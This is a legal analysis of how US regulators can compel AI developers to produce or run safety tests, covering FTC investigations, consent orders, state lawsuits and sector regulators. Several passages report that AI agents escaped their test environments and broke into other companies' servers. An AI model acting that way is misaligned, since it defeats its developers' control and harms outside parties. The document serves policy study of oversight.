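Some questions still required new work. The FTC asked for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of daily chat sessions per user, and for statistics on how often chatbots produced sexual content for users of different ages. A company that had never counted such content might have to run a classifier over its stored conversations, which is close to testing the model.

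The FTC can probably require a developer to analyze customer conversations it already has, if the work is not too burdensome. For example, it could order a special report on what share of last year's questions about pathogens got a useful answer from a model already on sale, which the developer can work out from its logs. An unreleased model has no customer logs, so answering the same question would take a new experiment, which the terms "reports" and "answers in writing" do not naturally cover. A civil investigative demand has the same limit, because it also covers only what a person has or knows.

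### The October 2026 demands

The FTC opened a broader investigation in summer 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and attacked other computer systems.

On 14 October the FTC sent each company a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents about security incidents and safeguards. Some of the incidents involved unreleased models, so the FTC sought records on models that no consumer had used.

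The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC plans to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Curi (2026) reports, in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law.

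### Releasing a model without adequate tests

Under Section 5(n) of the FTC Act, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

The FTC has used this test most often against companies with poor data security. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), it accused a hotel group of protecting its network so poorly that hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the complaint, the hackers stole payment details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. Wyndham argued that it was itself a victim and had not treated anyone unfairly, and that the FTC had never told companies what security they needed.

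The federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected both arguments. A company can be responsible for harm that criminals inflict if the harm was foreseeable. The court thought the statute gave enough warning despite the missing standards, because it tells companies to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security. Wyndham's excuse was especially poor after the second attack. The court decided only that the case could go ahead, and Wyndham then settled.

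The same reasoning applies to tests. Suppose a test would cost the imagined developer $500,000, including the delay, and would catch a fault that has a 2% chance of costing 100,000 users $400 each. The expected harm is 0.02 × 100,000 × $400 = $800,000, so skipping the test costs users more than it saves the developer. Users can't avoid the harm because they can't see the fault. The harm should be weighed against the cost of the test rather than the model's overall benefits, since the developer can run the test and still offer the model.

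The FTC would have more trouble with the first condition. A 2% chance of injury may not make it "likely", although the FTC has argued that a small chance of a very large harm can be enough. Someone would also have to guess the 2% figure before running the test. In the Wyndham case, the FTC could point to stolen card numbers and to basic precautions, such as firewalls, that other companies took. There is much less agreement about which tests a frontier model needs, so a developer that ran a dozen but missed the one that mattered could reasonably say it had been careful.

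The FTC's closest case so far is its 2023 complaint that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition on shoppers without first testing its accuracy. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on whether failing to test was unfair. Here, too, the shoppers had already suffered the harm.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

The FTC's unfairness authority is hardest to apply to the most serious harms. If the developer's model helped someone grow a pathogen, most victims would never have used the model, so the FTC would have to argue that they are still "consumers" under section 5(n).

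The FTC has one good precedent for holding a company responsible when other people use its product to harm strangers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they owned the accounts, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts. A federal appeals court in California held that the company had itself caused the injury, even though the account holders weren't its customers and other people had committed the fraud. The second condition, that victims could not reasonably have avoided the injury, is also easier to meet for strangers, who can do nothing to avoid harm from a model they don't use.

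But a biological attack would be a rare event with enormous consequences, unlike the frequent fraud at Neovi. It would also be hard to show that the attack depended on this particular model, since a weaker one might have been enough, as with the exploit demonstration behind the June recall. A court might also find a major question if an agency that mostly polices advertising, fraud and privacy began deciding which models are too dangerous to release.

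The FTC's recent position weakens the case further. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews. In December 2025 the Commission set aside the resulting order, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation. Its head of consumer protection said that the mere possibility of misuse was not a good reason to condemn a technology. A developer accused of enabling an attack would cite that decision in its defense.

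The FTC's case would be different if a developer's own agents caused the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a security test gained access to the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If agents stole people's personal data in an attack like that, the injury would not involve a criminal customer, and the case would resemble *Wyndham*, except that the company would be the intruder. The developer's failure to test whether the agents could escape would then be quite strong evidence against it.

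### Releasing a model with a false safety claim

To prove deception, the FTC must show a claim, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. It doesn't have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed.

Companies also need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The FTC has applied this rule to AI several times:

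| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay (2024) | Its chatbot could replace a human lawyer | It had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's |
| IntelliVision (2024) | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | It lacked the evidence to support the claim |
| Workado (2025) | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | An independent test found 53% on general text |

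All three companies settled, so no judge tested the FTC's evidence. But the rule that claims need support is decades old, and courts have often upheld it for other products.

Suppose the imagined developer announces that its model "cannot help anyone make a biological weapon", but its red-team reports describe two occasions on which it did. The FTC needs only the announcement and the reports to show deception. It doesn't have to decide how much testing would have been enough, because the developer set the standard when it made the claim. If the developer had run no such tests, the claim would still be deceptive because the developer had no basis for it. Deception law therefore indirectly requires new tests (level 3) from any company that wants to make safety claims.

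The developer's best defence would be that the claim was not material, because people choose a chatbot for its price and its answers, and few may care whether it could help a terrorist. This defence would be weak, because the FTC normally presumes that an express claim is material, and companies that buy AI for their staff often ask about safety. Vaguer language is safer for the developer, since a judge might dismiss "built responsibly" as a boast that nobody takes literally. "Our safest model yet" is riskier because it implies a comparison that the developer should be able to support.

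A developer can avoid liability for deception by publishing its mixed results honestly or by keeping quiet. But the largest frontier developers can't stay completely silent, because a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires them to publish a safety framework and to report their risk assessments when they release a new model. The FTC and the states can compare those publications with the companies' internal records.

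### What can the FTC do to a developer that loses?

The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice. It can order the company to stop, and the company can be fined if it breaks that order. Until 2021 the agency also recovered money for consumers by going straight to federal court, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. To get compensation for consumers now, the FTC generally has to complete its own proceedings and then prove that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

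Section 13(b) of the Act may be more powerful for an unreleased model. It lets the FTC ask a judge for an injunction when the agency has reason to believe a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. If the FTC obtained the red-team reports and a draft of the launch announcement three weeks before release, it could go to court before any customer had used the model.

A deception case would rarely delay the release (level 6), because the developer could delete the false claim and launch on schedule. To block the release, the FTC would have to persuade a judge that it was probably unfair before any customer had been injured. The risk of a lawsuit in launch week might still lead a developer to postpone voluntarily.

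### State attorneys general

Every state has a law against deceptive practices, and most of these laws also cover unfair ones. Attorneys general can usually demand documents and testimony under these laws before they sue. In August 2025, for example, Texas sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI over claims that their chatbots offered mental-health support.

In 2024, Texas used its consumer-protection law to challenge test results advertised by Pieces Technologies, which sells AI software to hospitals. The state accused the company of overstating the accuracy of a product that summarizes patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. It settled the case but denied wrongdoing.

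In December 2025 more than 40 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They asked the companies to test models before release for answers that flatter users or feed their delusions, and to let outside experts evaluate unreleased systems (level 4). The letter cannot compel the companies to do this, but it puts them on notice, and a state could later cite it against them, much as the FTC cited the earlier break-ins in its case against Wyndham.

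Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The lawsuit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

Two of the states want to restrict how OpenAI develops its models, as well as how it markets them. Florida asked in September for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants a court to halt tests of OpenAI's most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work.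 Arkansas also wants a ban on models that can improve themselves until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. No court appears to have granted any of these requests.

The requests fit the states' legal claims badly. Arkansas mainly alleges that OpenAI misled people about a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and gave bad medical advice. Judges normally tailor an injunction to the violation they have found, and this one would justify outside tests of how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users. It gives much weaker support for stopping research on unreleased models in another state. A halt on testing could also prevent OpenAI from finding the faults that worry Arkansas. The stronger argument is that OpenAI's agents have already escaped from their tests. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Florida's motion describes these escapes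 in detail. OpenAI replied that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

The money at stake gives the states more leverage than the FTC has. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. If a court treated each of 100,000 misled users as one violation, the basic fine would be $1 billion. Courts have considerable freedom in how they count violations, so OpenAI can't be sure the fine will be small. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the new lawsuits followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. A developer facing sums like these might accept outside testing as part of a settlement, even if no judge would have ordered it.

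The lawsuits could also produce conflicting orders because all nine states sued in their own courts. Florida's case against OpenAI had moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but these cases mostly rest on laws that apply to every business, which are harder to challenge.

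Delaware and California used a different power, the supervision of charities, when OpenAI reorganized its business in October 2025. Their attorneys general agreed not to oppose the plan, on conditions that included keeping a safety committee with the authority to halt a release. The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, so neither state can halt a release itself. The states could not get the same terms from a developer with no charity in its structure.

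### Demands that punish criticism

An agency that can investigate on suspicion alone can use an investigation as punishment. In 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, reported that the social network X had placed major brands' ads beside pro-Nazi posts. In May 2025, the FTC sent Media Matters a sweeping civil investigative demand in an inquiry into whether groups had organized advertising boycotts. Media Matters sued, and in August a federal judge in Washington blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech.

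The judge relied partly on hostile remarks that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had made about such groups before his appointment, and on the demand's breadth. The FTC argued that Media Matters could not challenge the demand until the agency tried to enforce it. The judge disagreed, because the demand was already making the group more cautious about what it published. In October 2025, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the injunction during the FTC's appeal. Five months earlier, it had ruled for Media Matters in a similar dispute with the Texas attorney general, so state demands can face the same objection.

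Anthropic could try this argument too. It has criticized the administration's AI policy, a federal judge has found that the Pentagon retaliated against it, and it told investors in October that it expected to keep attracting disproportionate scrutiny. But its case would be weaker than Media Matters', because the FTC sent OpenAI a demand of similar length on the same day and both companies had reported serious incidents. Anthropic would probably do better to challenge particular questions, such as any about its contacts with journalists or members of Congress.

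### Confidentiality

Developers worry less about the FTC reading a red-team report than about others seeing it afterward. Section 6(f) of the FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets or confidential commercial information. For the chatbot study, the FTC promised to report such information only in aggregate or anonymous form, and to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing anything marked confidential.

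The same section lets the FTC pass confidential material to federal and state law-enforcement agencies that promise to protect it. A report that Anthropic gives the FTC could therefore reach an attorney general preparing a lawsuit, and might also reach the BIS staff who investigate export crimes. CAISI, which tests models for the government, is not a law-enforcement agency, so this provision does not obviously let the FTC share results with it.

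### An agency under the president's control

The FTC's policy on AI has changed direction at least twice since 2024. Under the 2025 Action Plan, it reviewed old cases for harm to innovation, which led to the *Rytr* decision. In July 2026, it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer users' questions. Judging by the title of PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the agency was concerned with alleged political bias, which has little to do with dangerous capabilities. By October, Ferguson was among the officials saying that companies shouldn't release AI systems that aren't safe.

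These changes have followed the White House's priorities, and the law now does less to limit the White House's influence over the FTC. Congress let the president remove FTC commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and the Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935. President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without giving such a reason. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office. Ferguson now also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which announced in October 2026 that AI companies must report incidents immediately.

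Presidential control leaves the FTC's powers intact and may make them more useful to an administration that wants test results. The White House can coordinate a civil investigative demand with an export order or a purchasing ban, so a developer that refuses one agency may have to deal with all of them. Presidential control also gives developers a stronger basis for claiming retaliation. A president's attack on a company was weak evidence of the FTC's motives when the agency was independent, but a developer can now argue that it is stronger evidence because the commissioners know the president can dismiss them.

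## Do consent orders with recurring outside assessments work?

A consent order can require a developer to run new tests (level 3) for 20 years, which the FTC cannot require through an ordinary demand for information. But the outside assessments that usually come with these orders have a poor record. Google, Facebook and Twitter all paid penalties over things they did while under such orders, and there is no public sign that an assessor warned about the conduct in any of the three cases.

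### Why companies sign

After an investigation, FTC staff draft a complaint and negotiate an order with the company. If the commissioners approve, they usually publish the proposed order, take public comments for 30 days and then make it final. The FTC can also file the settlement in federal court for a judge to sign.

A company that signs a consent order avoids a trial and normally doesn't have to admit anything, but it gives up its right to appeal. Since the FTC mostly can't fine a first offender, signing may cost little at the time.

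A company can also agree to a consent decree that provides broader relief than a court could have awarded after a trial, as the Supreme Court held in *Firefighters v. City of Cleveland* (1986). A developer could therefore promise to run a pathogen test that no statute requires, and the FTC could enforce the promise.

The maximum penalty for breaking an FTC order was $53,088 per violation in 2025. Each day of a continuing failure counts as a violation, so skipping one required test for a year could cost about $19.4 million. If a court instead counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $5.3 billion. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, thinks people often exaggerate the threat of huge fines, because some breaches may count as only one violation. She adds that the Justice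 Department normally brings these penalty cases. The FTC can seek contempt itself if a judge signed the order, but it needs stronger proof.

### What the assessor checks

Facebook's 2012 FTC order was typical. It required an outside assessment within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, according to the IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. The company chose and paid the assessor. Under orders of this kind, the first report goes to the FTC, but the company may keep the later ones in its files until the agency asks for them.

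For these reports, Google and Facebook used a method called attestation, in which managers state what their privacy programme does and choose the criteria for judging it. The assessor looks for evidence that the statements are true. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar system to letting an athlete design the high-jump bar. Officials often called the reports audits, even though that word suggests that someone measured the company against an outside standard.

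Gray found that Google's assessor checked seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. A company could pass all seven and still misuse data. Even when these reports said something was "tested", the assessor might only have asked employees whether the managers' statements were correct. To check a password policy properly, an assessor would confirm that the policy exists and also try to create an account with a weak password.

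Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, so the full reports may have been better. But the FTC could read them in full, and the public record doesn't show that it found any of the later violations that way.

### Google, Facebook and Twitter

| Company and first order | What the government later alleged | Penalty | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2011 | It told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them by default, but did | $22.5 million (2012) | A Stanford researcher |
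| Facebook, 2012 | It misled users about their control over their data, including what their friends' apps could collect | $5 billion (2019) | Journalists and a former Cambridge Analytica employee |
| Twitter, 2011 | It used phone numbers and email addresses that people had given for security to target advertising | $150 million (2022) | Twitter itself |

Google's first assessment covered the period of the Safari tracking but, at least in the redacted version, did not mention it.

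Facebook's case is worse. In 2014 and 2015, a personality-quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Most of them had never installed the app, but it could read the profiles of its users' friends. The app's developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook knew about this by December 2015. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme for the two years to February 2017 and found that the programme's controls were working effectively.

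Of the 54 pages in PwC's report, 30 described how the firm had tested Facebook's privacy practices, according to CPO Magazine. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* notes that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the misuse. Either PwC didn't know because it depended too much on the company it was checking, or it knew and left the most important privacy failure of the period out of its published findings.

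Twitter's assessments were narrower. Its 2011 order followed break-ins by hackers, so the assessor reviewed its security programme every two years for ten years. An assessor checking whether outsiders could steal phone numbers might never ask whether the advertising department was using them. Assessments of an AI developer could miss problems in the same way if they covered how well the developer guarded its model's weights but not what the model could do.

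The penalties were large by the FTC's standards. Facebook's was about 9% of its 2018 revenue, but Twitter's was only about a dollar for each of the 140 million users affected. States can seek larger penalties. In 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had wilfully lied 26 times, including about an outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). A judge then ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*).

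### Tougher assessments since 2019

Facebook's 2019 settlement, which a judge approved in 2020, gave the FTC a say in choosing the assessor and barred the assessor from relying mainly on management's statements. It also required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to personally certify compliance.

In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. This suggests that a more independent assessor finds more, though it is only one case and the FTC was using the findings to argue for tougher terms. The agency then proposed to bar Meta from launching new or changed products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. A similar term for a frontier developer would let an outside assessor hold up a release (level 6). Meta is fighting the proposal, arguing that only the federal court in Washington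 can change the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

An agency can also put too much pressure on an assessor. In 2023 Twitter, by then part of X Corp., accused FTC staff of pushing its assessor, Ernst & Young, towards a negative report. A judge refused to end the consent order. Gray would have the FTC hire and direct assessors at the company's expense. This would make assessors less dependent on the company but more open to accusations that the agency had influenced their findings.

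### Rite Aid's facial recognition

The closest model for an AI testing order is the FTC's settlement with Rite Aid, the pharmacy chain accused of using untested facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The complaint (FTC, 2023) alleged that Rite Aid didn't ask its first vendor for test results, even though the vendor's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy.

According to the complaint, employees recorded thousands of false matches between December 2019 and July 2020. One person's entry in the database set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country in five days. In another incident, staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

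The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its stores for five years. After that, the company could use it only if it tested the system before deployment and at least once a year, in conditions close to those in its stores. For each test, Rite Aid had to measure how often the system was wrong, find out why, and check whether errors fell more heavily on people of a particular race, sex or age.

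Rite Aid also could not deploy a system without reliable scientific evidence that its outputs were likely to be accurate. The company therefore had to run new tests and could not deploy a system that did badly on them.

The order also required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. It let the FTC approve or reject the assessor, who had to list the evidence examined and the hours each team member worked. But these assessments covered only information security. Rite Aid would have run the facial recognition tests itself, with no outside assessor checking them. To see the records, the FTC would have had to request them, and Rite Aid would then have had 14 days to produce them.

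Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, more than three years before the ban was due to end, so nobody will find out how well this would have worked. The company's history isn't encouraging. It was already under a 2010 data security order with outside assessments every two years, and the FTC also accused it of violating that order.

### Orders too vague to enforce

The Rite Aid order is long and detailed partly because the FTC had lost an earlier case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory. A music-sharing program on the billing manager's work computer had exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. LabMD refused to settle, and in 2016 the FTC ordered it to set up a data security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

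In *LabMD, Inc. v. FTC* (2018), the federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD to run a reasonable data-security programme. Judge Gerald Tjoflat assumed that the company had acted unfairly but held that a command to be reasonable was unenforceable. He imagined the FTC accusing LabMD of omitting a measure, and two equally qualified experts disagreeing before a trial judge about whether a reasonable programme needed it. The judge would have no basis in the order for deciding which expert was right. If the judge sided with the FTC, the agency could return with a claim that another measure was missing, and the court would soon be helping to run the business.

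Most of the FTC's existing data security settlements had similar wording, according to Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018). In a blog post, Hartzog and a co-author (2018) considered the LabMD ruling narrow and "far from crippling". Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders* describes how the FTC kept using such orders and made them more specific, which supports that view.

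An order telling an AI developer to "test your models adequately before release" would fail in the same way. Even if the developer settled and gave up its right to appeal, it could still argue, when the FTC tried to punish it, that the order did not clearly forbid what it had done.

### What an order for a frontier developer might require

The FTC needs a plausible violation before it can demand a settlement. Suppose the imagined developer had falsely announced that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, which would be a strong deception case. A settlement might contain these terms:

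1. The developer makes no claim about what its models cannot do, or how well its safeguards work, without test results to support it.
2. Before releasing a model more capable than its last, it tests whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, attack a network or escape from a test environment. An annex specifies the tools, time and scoring for each test. The developer runs the tests with safeguards on and again with them removed.
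3. An outside assessor, whom the developer pays and the FTC approves, gets access to the unreleased model, repeats some tests and adds others. The assessor sends the report to the FTC and the developer on the same day.
4. The developer waits two weeks after the report before releasing the model. If the model exceeds a limit in the annex, the developer fixes the problem and the assessor tests it again before release.
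5. The developer reports serious safety incidents within ten days, produces records within 14 days of a request, and has its chief executive certify compliance every year.
6. The developer and the FTC update the annex each year, and a judge settles any disagreement.

These terms reach levels 1 to 4 and can delay a release (level 6). At level 4, the assessor gets access rather than government staff, and the developer keeps its weights. If the assessor started today and took four weeks, the developer could still release its model in six weeks as planned.

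The order ties assessments to releases because a two-year cycle would be too slow. A developer that released a major model every three months would release eight models between reports.

The annual update is the weakest part of the design. *LabMD* requires precise terms, but a precise test written in 2026 may be too easy by 2028 to reveal anything. Letting a judge settle disputes over new tests would involve the court in the developer's business, which is what Tjoflat objected to. It would help if the order named an outside body, such as CAISI, and applied that body's published tests unless the developer objected within 30 days.

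A developer might also refuse to sign. A judge who found the announcement deceptive would almost certainly order the first term and might order some of the tests. The waiting period and the limits on the model go well beyond correcting a false statement, so the FTC would have to bargain for them. The FTC would have more leverage if the developer also faced state lawsuits or if the developer's agents had attacked someone's computers.

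### When a later commission changes its mind

FTC consent orders can end before their twenty-year term is up, because the FTC can reopen them when facts or law change or when it thinks the public interest requires it. Rytr's settlement, which banned the company from offering an AI tool for writing customer reviews, became final on 16 December 2024. The Commission set it aside on 22 December 2025, its first action under the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

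The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that the complaint gave no example of a customer publishing a false review. The Commission therefore saw no benefit in the settlement that would justify its burden on innovation. Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the settlement as a commissioner, was chairman by then. Rytr agreed to have the order set aside, so the agency didn't need to give the company the usual 30 days to respond.

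An order based on a proven false claim would be much harder to dismiss this way than one based only on what a model might help criminals do. In the same decision, the Commission said it would keep acting against companies that deceive people about their AI, and cited its DoNotPay settlement as an example.

X petitioned the FTC on 15 May 2026 to release it from Twitter's 2022 order (Budington, *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, 2026). It argues that the order hinders its AI work (Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order*, 2026). Twelve states support the petition and privacy groups oppose it (MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*, 2026). The FTC has not announced a decision.

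Putting a settlement in a court order gives it some protection, because the FTC needs a judge's approval to end it. But a judge can't make the agency read the assessments or bring a case when a developer ignores them. State attorneys general who had joined the settlement could still enforce it themselves.

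## Which sector regulators can already demand AI test data?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep an AI medical device off the market until its maker has tested it (levels 3 and 6). Bank supervisors can read almost anything in a bank's files about the AI it uses. The road-safety regulator can demand records and force recalls, but it doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. All these powers apply to a product sold for a particular use, or to a firm the agency supervises. A frontier developer mostly sells a general model that other companies build on, so the regulators have much less power over the model than over the device, car or bank that uses it.

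### Medical devices

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Many low-risk devices need no review. A company whose device resembles one already on sale must show the FDA that the new one is about as safe and effective, and most AI devices are reviewed this way. The riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials. If the evidence is insufficient, the FDA can ask for more and pause the review deadline until it arrives. As with an export licence, the FDA doesn't have to order a test, because a company that won't run it can't sell the device.

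In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence it wants for AI devices. It asks companies to describe their training and test data, keep the two sets separate, report how uncertain their results are, and break the results down by type of patient. Suppose an AI device that reads scans finds 92 of the 100 tumours in its test set. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 96%, so the device might miss anywhere from one tumour in 25 to one in seven. If only ten of those tumours were in patients under 40, the results would be very weak evidence of how well the device works for younger people. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it can expect its FDA reviewer to ask for the same information.

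AI medical devices often change after they go on sale, and a significant change normally needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, the law has let a company agree a plan for later changes with the FDA. The plan describes each change, how the company will test it, and what could go wrong. For example, a company might get permission to retrain its scan reader on images from new hospitals, as long as the reader still finds 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The FDA wants the changes to be specific, so a plan to switch to whatever model a supplier releases next would probably fail.

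Two kinds of software largely escape FDA review. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision aids for doctors, provided that they don't analyse medical images and that the doctor can check the reasons for a recommendation instead of relying on it. General chatbots largely escape because review depends on the maker's intended use, which the FDA judges heavily by marketing. A developer can generally offer an assistant that answers questions about chest pain without sending the FDA any test results, but would need to send them if it sold the same model as a tool for diagnosing heart attacks.

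### Cars

Carmakers certify their own vehicles, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) mostly learns about driving software once it is on the road. Its main source is a standing order from 2021 that makes named companies report crashes. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and was meant to streamline reporting, according to Mayer Brown (2025). It covers crashes in which a driverless system or one of the more advanced driver aids was on within 30 seconds of impact. Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or hit a pedestrian or cyclist. They also report lesser crashes of driverless cars every month if the damage exceeds $1,000.

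Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* gave April 2026 as the expiry date of NHTSA's crash reporting order and described a planned rule to make it permanent. In a 2026 paperwork filing, the Department of Transportation still describes the reporting duty as current.

Crash reports leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In autumn 2025 a video showed a driverless Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation after seeing news reports. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar incidents, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, which the company had to answer, and in December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update.

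NHTSA can demand existing records, sworn answers and inspections (levels 1 and 2), and can fine companies that mislead it. Cruise, a driverless-car company, paid the agency $1.5 million after omitting from a 2023 crash report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But NHTSA can't generally make a company pass a test before launch. It comes closest with vehicles that don't meet safety standards, such as cars without a steering wheel. These need an exemption, and NHTSA can attach conditions to it. Mayer Brown reports that in 2025 the agency opened one of its exemption programmes to vehicles made in the United States.

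NHTSA has an advantage over the FDA in dealing with suppliers because it regulates makers of vehicle equipment as well as carmakers. It said in 2016 that equipment includes software, so it could directly question a developer whose model helped steer a car.

### Banks

Bank examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs without suspecting a violation. By June 2026 they were asking about AI in every examination, according to a source in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). They want banks to map their uses of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions checks, and to say who can shut a system down. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October examiners were also asking whether banks used Chinese models and could control autonomous agents.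 State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, got their own list of questions to ask and documents to request in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The written standards have loosened over the same months. Federal guidance from 2011 told banks to have independent experts check their models and said vendors should provide test results showing that their products work. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced it. Under the new guidance, banks should still validate vendors' models, but it no longer says vendors should provide test results, and it accepts that they may withhold their code, data or methods. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

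The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which a footnote calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that a bank's general duty to manage its risks still covers them. Examiners can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. But they have no agreed description of adequate testing for a chatbot, so two examiners may well ask for different things. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised a request for information on the subject.

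Examiners may also find it harder to act on a bad answer. On 27 August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalized a higher bar for formal criticism of a bank (PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026)). The change does not affect examiners' power to ask, so a bank that has barely tested its AI must still say so, but it has less reason to fear formal criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to scrap such limits on examiners.

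### Aircraft and insurance

The Federal Aviation Administration has the most direct testing power of any sector regulator. Anyone who wants approval for a new aircraft design must run tests to show that it meets the standards, and must let the agency run its own ground and flight tests. These requirements would cover AI in the flight controls.

State insurance departments can examine the insurers they license. About half the states have adopted a 2023 model bulletin that warns insurers to expect requests for their AI testing records. It also encourages insurers to sign contracts that let them audit their AI vendors and require the vendors to cooperate with the regulator's inquiries.

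### A bank builds on a frontier model

Suppose a bank wants to use the imagined developer's new model to review small-business loan applications. The model reads each file and recommends a decision, and an employee makes the final decision.

An examiner can easily get the bank's own tests of this tool. If the bank has never checked whether the model turns down sound businesses, the examiner can press the bank to run the model on a few thousand old applications and compare the results with what happened to the loans. The bank can run this new test (level 3) without the developer's help, and it is a better test of this tool than anything in the developer's files.

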